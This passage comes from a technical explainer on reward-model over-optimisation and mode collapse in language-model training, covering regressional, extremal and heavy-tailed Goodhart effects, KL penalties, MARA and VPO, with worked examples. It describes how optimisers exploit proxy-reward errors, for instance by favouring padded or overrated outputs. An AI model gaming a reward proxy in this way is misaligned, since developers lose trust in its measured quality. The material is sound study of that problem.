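The theory also assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance. In practice, they can collect new comparisons on the optimised policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues' formula would make the peak gain proportional to the number of rounds if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stayed the same in each round and the distances added up, but those assumptions cannot hold for long. In gold-model simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds reduced over-optimisation, but that the improvement began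 to level off after about three.

### Do gold-model results carry over to people?

Stiennon and colleagues' experiment with human judges showed that quality rises and then falls as a learned reward is pushed higher. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) found the same pattern in a broader task, following written instructions. It trained a reward model on crowdworkers' comparisons of answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. As reinforcement learning, best-of-n and a method that trains on best-of-n outputs pushed the reward higher, human judges preferred the answers more often at first and then less often.

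The same experiment gives a reason to distrust the position of the peak in simulations. When GPT-4 with a single prompt replaced the crowdworkers, the decline disappeared, and best-of-n with 1,024 draws looked much better than reinforcement learning, although human judges had ranked reinforcement learning higher. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, about as often as another person did, so poor agreement does not explain the difference.

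The difference may come from how consistent the labels were. A single human label differed from the majority of three about 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4's labels. When the experimenters used 13 differently prompted simulated judges and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, the decline returned. They hypothesise that inconsistent labels produce a worse reward model, which fails with less optimisation.

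Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled pairs with perfect consistency, and their proxies still failed, so over-optimisation can occur without label noise. People label less consistently, though, and a reward model trained on their labels may withstand less optimisation pressure than the curves suggest. The proxies also shared the gold model's basic design, which may have led them to make similar errors.

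A gold model also doesn't measure any gap between the labels and what people want. In the riddle example, the gold model scored the pothole answer higher than "A sponge", so the change counted as an improvement in the experiment.

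## Why does a stronger optimiser pick out the proxy's mistakes?

An answer can get a high proxy score because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, and choosing the highest score selects for both. True quality therefore rises less than the proxy score. This alone does not explain why quality eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because a fall requires a particular kind of error in the proxy.

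### Lucky errors shrink the gains

Suppose the proxy score $U$ is the true quality $V$ plus an unrelated random error $\varepsilon$, and that both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of an answer with proxy score $u$:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \mathbb{E}[V] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}\,\big(u - \mathbb{E}[U]\big)$$

If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, each accounts on average for half of the amount by which a high proxy score exceeds the mean. The highest-scoring of 100 draws then has a proxy score about 3.55 above the mean, with 1.77 from quality and 1.77 from error. With a perfect proxy, the selected answer's quality would be about 2.51 above the mean. Doubling the standard deviation of the error lowers the gain in quality from 1.77 to 1.12.

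This effect is called regressional Goodhart, a term from a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

Regressional Goodhart cannot make quality fall under these assumptions. The fraction is always positive, so a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. In the first example, going from 100 draws to 1,000 raises the gain from 1.77 to 2.29. Correcting for luck by shrinking every score towards the average would estimate the winner's quality more accurately, but it would not change which answer wins if all the scores are equally noisy.

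### Unfamiliar answers can reverse them

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches outputs where the usual relationship between proxy and quality no longer holds. Suppose longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data. The model may learn that longer is always better, even though extra length stops helping beyond some point. Few ordinary samples are long enough to reveal the mistake, but a strong optimiser finds the ones that are.

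An example with three possible outputs shows the reversal.

| Output | Base probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly ranks A above B, but it ranks C first although C is the worst. If two random draws differ, the proxy ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because C is rarely one of them.

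Best-of-n returns B only if every draw is B, which has probability $0.49^n$. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability $1 - 0.98^n$. Otherwise it returns A. Expected quality is therefore

$$0.6 \cdot 0.49^n + 0.9\,(0.98^n - 0.49^n) + 0.4\,(1 - 0.98^n)$$

| Draws | Returns A | Returns B | Returns C | Average proxy | Average quality | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
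| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0.777 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 0.613 | 0.844 | 0.489 |
| 6 | 87.2% | 1.4% | 11.4% | 0.620 | 0.839 | 0.426 |
| 34 | 50.3% | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.630 | 0.652 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 0.637 | 0.466 | 0.391 |

The first few draws mostly replace B with A, so quality rises. After four draws B is nearly gone, and further draws mostly replace A with C. From 19 draws on, quality is lower than with no selection and keeps falling towards 0.4, although the proxy score rises throughout.

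Entropy falls as B disappears, rises as C becomes as common as A, then falls towards zero as C replaces A. It is 0.49 nats at both 4 and 82 draws, but average quality is 0.84 at 4 draws and 0.50 at 82, so the quality of the outputs cannot be inferred from their entropy.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give a general condition for this decline. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs whose proxy score has rank $u$, from 0 to 1. The expected quality of best-of-n is

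$$\int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is the density of the winner's rank, as in the derivation of the KL formula, and it shifts towards the top ranks as $n$ grows. Quality can fall with more draws only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. In the example, $Q$ is 0.6 for the bottom 49% of outputs, 0.9 for the next 49%, and 0.4 for the top 2%.

Such a downturn may not show up in a reward model's average accuracy. With 64 draws, the highest-scoring draw comes from the top 1% of outputs almost half the time, but a standard accuracy test gives those outputs very little weight.

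### Heavy-tailed errors

Quality can also fall when the error is unrelated to quality, if the error has a heavy tail. A heavy tail means that the probability of an error shrinks more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger.

Suppose half of all answers are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The proxy score is the quality plus a random error. An answer that scores 5 is either good with an error of 4 or bad with an error of 5. The probability that it is good depends on how much rarer an error of 5 is than an error of 4. The table compares three error distributions: a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a Laplace distribution with scale 1, whose tail is exponential, and a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom.

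| Proxy score | Good, normal error | Good, Laplace error | Good, Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

With normal error, an error of 5 is about 90 times rarer than an error of 4, so a high score probably comes from a good answer. With Student's t error, errors of 99 and 100 are almost equally likely, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that, when quality is bounded, best-of-n approaches the best possible quality under normal error as n grows, levels off under Laplace error, and returns to the average quality of unselected answers under heavy-tailed error.

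El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. They find that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution.

The return to average can be slow. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, quality began to fall within 512 draws when the errors followed a Student's t distribution with up to six degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

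### Why a KL penalty may not help

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail to protect true quality if the reward has a heavy tail. In that case, for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

The proof uses a policy that makes extremely high rewards slightly more likely. Suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so the chance of a reward above 1,000 is one in a billion. A policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average reward by about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Producing rewards above a million 0.001% of the time gives the same gain with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a reward above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, either change would raise the average by about 10, with a KL divergence of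 about 10 nats.

If true quality has a light tail, it barely changes under such a policy, because nearly all outputs are the same as before and the few extreme ones get their high rewards from the proxy's errors. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

The theorem shows that these policies exist but does not show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds and that a bounded reward prevents the problem. Best-of-n also makes such policies harder to reach, because it can multiply an output's probability by at most $n$. Raising a one-in-a-billion event to 1% takes about ten million draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form for a class of rewards that includes some heavy tails, though not tails like $1/t^3$. Even when best-of-n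 avoids the severe form, in which a policy earns enormous rewards with almost no KL divergence, its answers may not improve, and their quality can still return to average as draws increase.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. Rewards for random tokens gave less clear results in the larger model, so they then searched for token sequences that it would overrate. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This is evidence against extreme tails in these models, but the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

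### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation, which should not happen if the proxy's error is light-tailed and unrelated to quality. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happened because the error depends on quality, although they cannot rule out that Gao and colleagues' reward models had heavier tails than the ones Kwa's team tested.

An error that averages zero at every level of quality can still depend on quality, because its spread can vary from level to level. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, scores are exact except for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, whose scores are noisy. The highest scores come almost entirely from this noisy group, so selection cannot push expected quality much beyond one standard deviation above average, however many answers there are to choose from.

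If bad answers have the noisiest scores, strong selection favours bad answers. Gui and colleagues prove that, when the proxy's error is normally distributed, best-of-n eventually selects answers from the quality level where the error varies most as n grows. In one simulation where this lowered quality, the proxy still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study tasks where every answer is either correct or wrong. Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy rises at first and later falls. The highest score among the wrong answers catches up at roughly

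$$n^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If right answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the turning point is about 7 draws. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25 instead, the turning point is about 3,000 draws. The formula is an approximation for large $n$, so the first figure is only a rough guide, but a small change in spread can move the turning point a long way.

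Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and programming problems. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. This pattern can produce a decline in accuracy, although perhaps only after more draws than anyone would use.

Gui and colleagues found few declines in accuracy with smaller numbers of draws. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, drawing 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top eighth of answers by score was less accurate than the average answer. With one model, accuracy peaked at two draws and had dropped by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, it fell from the start, by up to 17.1 points.

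Their results also suggest that ordinary accuracy tests are more useful than the theory implies. Ranking accuracy was about as good as a measure of the top scores at predicting where limiting the number of draws would help.

### When errors do no harm

Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks the samples, so adding a constant to every score or stretching the scale unevenly makes no difference if the order stays the same. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty's weight, so a change of scale can alter the optimisation pressure.

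An error also does no harm if it never changes which answer wins. In the three-output example, B's proxy score could be anything below 0.62 without affecting the results. Lowering C's score from 0.64 to 0.60 would put A at the top, and quality would rise towards 0.9 with no decline. The proxy would still overrate C by 0.20 and wrongly rank it above B.

For training with a KL penalty, Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows what happens when the reward includes an irrelevant feature. Write the reward as $v + s$, where $v$ is true quality and $s$ is the bonus for the feature. The ideal policy then multiplies the probability of each level of quality by

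$$e^{v/\beta}\, m(v), \qquad m(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[e^{s/\beta} \mid v\right]$$

and rescales. If the feature is unrelated to quality, $m$ is the same at every level and cancels. The policy improves as if the feature were not there. This requires $m$ to be finite, which fails if the bonus has a heavy tail.

Suppose half of all answers are correct, a correct answer earns 1 point, padding adds 2, and $\beta$ is 1. If half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are padded, the ideal policy answers correctly 73% of the time. If half of the wrong answers are padded but none of the correct ones are, it answers correctly only 39% of the time, compared with 50% before training.

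Errors on rare outputs may matter less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models with rewards. In a simple model where each output has its own parameter, that parameter grows at a rate equal to the output's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. In the three-output example, A's parameter initially grows about 19 times as fast as C's, although C has the higher score. A limited training run would therefore mostly move the policy towards A.

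Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have little effect over a fixed training time, but this guarantee weakens as training gets longer. In a real network, outputs also share parameters, so rewarding one padded answer can make other padded answers more likely. An error can even help, because training can stall on a common but mediocre answer, and a proxy that underrates that answer can speed up progress towards a better one.

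A weak correlation between proxy and quality among the top-scoring outputs does not prove harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a benign case in which this correlation falls to zero while expected quality keeps rising.

### Harm close to the reference model

An optimiser can sometimes find a serious error without searching far. Wahi's second proxy for the five answers to "Why is the sky blue?" scores the wrong answer "It reflects the sea" at 0.90 and the correct explanation at 0.85. The reference model already gives the wrong answer half the time.

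With this proxy, best-of-n reduces quality from the start. Average quality drops from 0.31 with one draw to 0.18 with two and 0.05 with four. At four draws, the KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.49 nats. With the original proxy, which overrated rare answers, quality peaked at 0.68 at a divergence of 1.11 nats. Quality was much higher in the distribution further from the reference model, so KL divergence alone does not measure the risk of over-optimisation.

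KL divergence does limit how much worse the proxy's overestimate can become. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width $M$, the average gap between proxy and quality can change by at most

$$M\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

For the second sky proxy, $M$ is 0.95, so at 0.49 nats the gap can grow by at most 0.47, and it grows by 0.40. Holding the policy to 0.01 nats would cap the growth at 0.07.

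## Why does optimisation narrow the range of outputs even when the reward is right?

In the sky example, selecting by true quality still returned one answer almost every time. Reinforcement learning can narrow a generator's outputs in the same way. Even a perfect reward may score one good answer slightly above another, and strong optimisation turns that small difference into a large difference in probability.

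### The tilted distribution

Writing the KL-penalised objective, with its penalty weight $\beta$, as a single sum shows which policy does best:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}$$

The lower part of the fraction does not add up to one, so divide it by its total, $\zeta$, to get a probability distribution:

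$$G(y) = \frac{1}{\zeta}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, G) + \beta \ln \zeta$. Only the KL term depends on the policy, and it is zero when $\pi$ equals $G$ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore the tilted distribution $G$, with $\beta$ acting as its temperature.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that every output the reference model can produce keeps some probability in $G$, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse. But that probability can be too small to matter. Dividing the probabilities of two outputs cancels $\zeta$ and gives their odds:

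$$\frac{G(y_1)}{G(y_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y_1) - R(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two poems. Their true quality is 0.9 and 0.8, and the reward for each poem equals its true quality.

| $\beta$ | Odds in favour of the better poem | Share of the other poem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 47.5% |
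| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ to 1 | Effectively zero |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. With a penalty this weak, even a flawless training algorithm with unlimited computing power would produce a policy that writes only one of the two poems. The formula holds for any generator, including image models. If the reward is the model's own confidence, the reward itself favours narrower outputs.

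A stronger penalty keeps more variety but also makes bad outputs more likely. With $\beta$ at 1, a poem of quality 0.3 would appear more than half as often as the best one.

### Good answers that the reference model finds unlikely

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer, and developers typically give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two correct answers then have the same reward, so their relative odds are the same in the tilted distribution as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$.

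Suppose a model solves a geometry problem by algebra 30% of the time and by a neat construction 2% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. With a very small $\beta$, the wrong answers disappear, and the model uses algebra 93.75% of the time and the construction 6.25% of the time. The construction is about three times as common as before, but algebra is still 15 times as common as the construction. Weakening the penalty further would not change that ratio.

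When two answers have different rewards, $\beta$ determines whether the policy is more likely to produce the familiar answer or the better one. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, the familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference probability of about 1.7%, while the better answer has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of about 0.26%. The policy keeps both answers only within a narrow range of $\beta$. They are equally likely when $\beta$ is about 0.132. At 0.15 the familiar answer is 1.3 times as likely as the better one, at 0.10 the better answer is 1.8 times as likely as the familiar one, and at 0.01 it is about ten billion times as likely.

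Real training can narrow the outputs more than the tilted distribution would. In Shang and colleagues' simple model of policy gradient training, common outputs gain faster than rare ones. The parameter for algebra starts out growing 15 times as fast as the parameter for the construction, although both solutions are correct. Without a KL penalty, the odds of algebra over the construction rise from 15:1 to about 200:1 by the time accuracy reaches 99%.

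*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward. A KL penalty counteracts this pressure but does not remove it. *Anchored Policy Optimization* describes a feedback loop in mathematics training, where penalising mistakes can strengthen whichever approach is already dominant.

Another proposed cause is the direction of the KL divergence. Policies are usually trained to minimise the reverse form, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$, which *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes as concentrating a distribution on a single peak of its target. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when the model is too simple to match the target, as when someone fits one bell curve to data with two peaks, but a large network can match both peaks.

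They also work out the target for a penalty in the forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is $\beta\, p_{\text{ref}}(y) / (\Lambda - R(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. If the two poems are the only possible outputs and $\beta$ is 0.01, the forward penalty lowers the odds from 22,000 to 1 to about 20 to 1. The direction of the penalty can therefore matter a lot when rewards differ, but it has no effect when they are equal, because both targets then keep the reference model's odds.

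### Changing the reward to keep more answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose adjusting the rewards so that the tilted distribution gives every good answer the same probability. They call the method mode anchored reward augmentation, or MARA. The developer sets a threshold for a good answer, and answers below it keep their reward. Among the good answers in a batch, the program finds the one that the reference model considers most likely, $z$. It then gives every good answer $y$ the reward

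$$\bar{R}(y) = R(z) + \beta \ln \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In the geometry example with $\beta$ at 0.1, algebra keeps its reward of 1 and the construction gets $1 + 0.1 \ln 15$, or 1.27. The extra 0.27 exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so each solution ends up with about half the probability. However, differences in quality above the threshold no longer count. The largest bonuses also go to rare outputs, so a flawed reward that overrates a rare bad answer could do more damage than before.

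In a small test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to produce either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still followed the required format.

They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real user requests with a learned reward, and tested it on creative questions. GRPO and RLOO in the table are standard reinforcement learning algorithms that compare several answers to the same prompt. The quality scores came from a different reward model than the one used in training.

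| Training | Quality score | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The forward version beat RLOO by about two standard errors on both quality and the number of distinct kinds of answer. The reverse version's advantage on those measures was within the noise. Answers became less varied in meaning under all four kinds of training, and MARA did not prevent this.

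The results for drug discovery were similar. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an algorithm that trains a language model to write chemical structures. Across two tasks and two score thresholds, the average number of unique high-scoring molecules rose by 4% to 12%. The number of structurally distinct groups did not increase, and in one case it fell from 67 to 59. One possible reason for both results is that MARA evens out the probabilities of individual outputs. If a model can phrase one idea in a thousand ways and another in ten, giving every phrasing the same probability still makes the first idea a hundred times as common.

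### Which stage of training removes the variety?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of this loss in language models in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 Reddit posts from a 7-billion-parameter model, before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The training sharply reduced the variety of word sequences and meanings among summaries of the same post. But a measure of how often the summaries contradicted each other barely changed, and early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful loss of variety.

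In their test of the KL penalty, raising $\beta$ reduced variety further and also lowered quality. This contradicts the simple theory, in which a higher $\beta$ should pull the policy back towards the more varied starting model. The tilted distribution describes where perfect training would end, and a real run can end somewhere else.

Current models also give similar answers to open-ended requests, though how similar is disputed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, drew 50 responses per model to each of 100 such requests. They compared responses by cosine similarity, which is near 1 for texts with almost the same meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

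Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to share a topic and vocabulary. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so shared topic and vocabulary don't explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river. Neither study collected answers from people, so these figures don't show how much more varied a human group would be.

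Reward training may not be the main cause of the narrowing. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then train it on preferences and with reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracks the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through these stages on 15 tasks. The table shows how much the variety of meaning in its outputs changed, as a percentage of the original model's.

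| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two other models. RL-Zero, which used reinforcement learning without imitation, kept nearly all of its variety. That comparison understates how much reinforcement learning can narrow outputs, because most RL-Zero models were trained on a single kind of task and none had a reward for creative writing. A judging model rated RL-Zero's stories above the original model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% for Think and Instruct. Where the reward did apply, it could narrow the outputs a great deal. Instruct's reinforcement learning stage removed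 37% of the original variety on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) likewise found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models gave very similar answers straight after supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages added little to the similarity. They argue that models pick up these common answers earlier, during initial training on large amounts of text. To test this, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about a thousand examples, including one that called time a sandwich. The model still used a river in 48% of its metaphors about time, and never used a sandwich. It repeated an implausible metaphor only when the fine-tuning examples included five to seven copies of it.

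Other work attributes the narrowing to different training stages. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its fine-tuning data. The stage that causes the narrowing probably depends on the data each developer uses. Narrowing is also not universal, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied outputs than the data they should match.

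### A preference for familiar text

Annotators' preferences can also narrow the range of outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators tend to prefer answers to which a language model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias. Even a reward model that predicted annotators' choices perfectly would learn this bias.

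The odds formula shows how much such a bias can matter. Suppose it adds $\alpha \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ to a reward that otherwise equals true quality $v(y)$. The tilted distribution is then proportional to

$$p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{v(y)/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the reference probabilities are squared, so odds of 15 to 1 between two equally good answers become 225 to 1. With an unbiased reward, the odds would stay at 15 to 1. Weakening the KL penalty strengthens the bias because it raises the exponent on the reference probabilities.

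### Better on the first try, worse over many?

Narrowing can reduce the number of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts at each. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 5%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 17.5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts, the original model is almost certain to solve the hard problem at least once, while the trained model has only a 12% chance.

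*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers often narrows the range of outputs, raising Pass@1 and lowering Pass@k. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and others in which the original models overtook the trained ones when both had many attempts.

The tilted distribution cannot explain such a drop. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, perfect training changes this to

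$$\frac{p\, e^{1/\beta}}{p\, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

which is never lower than $p$. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a success rate of 5% becomes 28%. Success over any number of independent attempts therefore cannot fall either. A drop in Pass@k must come from imperfect training, for instance because all problems share the same network, and an update that helps with easy problems can hurt on hard ones.

Measurements differ on how common the drop is. On GSM8K, Karouzos and colleagues found that the original and trained models all produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on 94% to 97% of problems, although single-attempt accuracy was 56% for the original model and 93% for Think. The 16-attempt scores had little room to rise or fall, so they are weak evidence about harder problems.

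*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and untrained models on four tasks, scoring each model by the best of several attempts. In a maze game, the model trained with GRPO scored 0.432 with three attempts, compared with 0.341 for the untrained model. With 30 attempts, the trained model still scored 0.432 because its attempts were nearly identical, while the untrained model reached 0.714. On the other three tasks, the trained model stayed far ahead. In tool use, for example, it scored 0.925 with 30 attempts, compared with 0.123 for the untrained model. Extra attempts helped the untrained model only where it could already produce good answers occasionally.

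### When is variety worth having?

Some questions, such as what the capital of France is, need only one answer, and some of the variety that training removes consists of mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that too much diversity means random, unhelpful responses. To separate the loss of mistakes from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was real narrowing, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. They also cite Shypula and others (2025), who found that preference-trained models were more varied than other models once low-quality outputs were excluded.

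Narrowing the range of outputs can be worthwhile even in creative work. Think and Instruct produced stories with about 63% less variety than the original model's, measured by the effective number of different outputs, but the judging model almost always preferred them. A reader who sees one story benefits, though the loss of variety becomes noticeable when many readers compare their stories.

Variety has a more direct use when a program generates many candidates and searches among them, since near-identical candidates give the search nothing to choose from. Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), the method that Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues propose, trains a model for this use. It relies on rewards that have several parts, such as whether a program passes each of several tests. The model writes three answers in a row, seeing the earlier ones as it writes. The training program then draws random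 weights $w$ for the parts of the reward, finds the best of the three answers under each set of weights, and averages the results:

$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\left[\max_{y \in S}\; w \cdot r(y)\right]$$

Suppose the reward has two parts, and three possible answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). With equal weights, the balanced answer has the highest average, 0.6, so ordinary training would teach the model to give it every time. Under VPO, a set containing only the balanced answer also scores 0.6, but a set of the two specialised answers scores 0.75, and a set of all three scores 0.76. If the set had room for only two answers, training would drop the balanced one, even though it is the best under equal weights.

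The table gives the best score among 30 candidates, using the fixed weights that GRPO trained on. The Max@k method trains directly for the best score in a group of attempts.

| Task | Untrained | GRPO | Max@k | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.714 | 0.432 | 0.577 | 0.593 |
| MuSiQue (questions needing several documents) | 0.423 | 0.728 | 0.802 | 0.832 |
| EUREQA (chains of reasoning) | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.279 |
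| ToolRL (tool use) | 0.123 | 0.925 | 0.954 | 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO on all four tasks, but it only matched Max@k on tool use, and in the maze the untrained model beat every trained one. VPO was also weaker with few candidates. With three, GRPO led it on tool use by 0.921 to 0.897. On MuSiQue, GRPO still trailed VPO when given three times as many training samples, so extra feedback during training does not explain VPO's advantage there.

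On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, GRPO did better with a single attempt, but VPO overtook it as attempts increased. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues then ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly revises its most promising programs, on 32 problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. Over 200 rounds, the search kept finding new solutions with the VPO model, while progress with the GRPO model soon stopped.

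The best-of-30 scores use the same reward to select a candidate and to grade it, so the selected candidate is always the best of the 30 by that reward. A search that used a flawed score could select an overrated candidate instead, and a more varied pool may contain more overrated candidates.

VPO also needs a reward whose parts favour different answers. On UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used five reward-model ratings that rose and fell almost together. The same answer tended to score highest whatever the weights, and VPO's best scores were no higher than those of ordinary training.

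## What happens when a model is trained to be confident?

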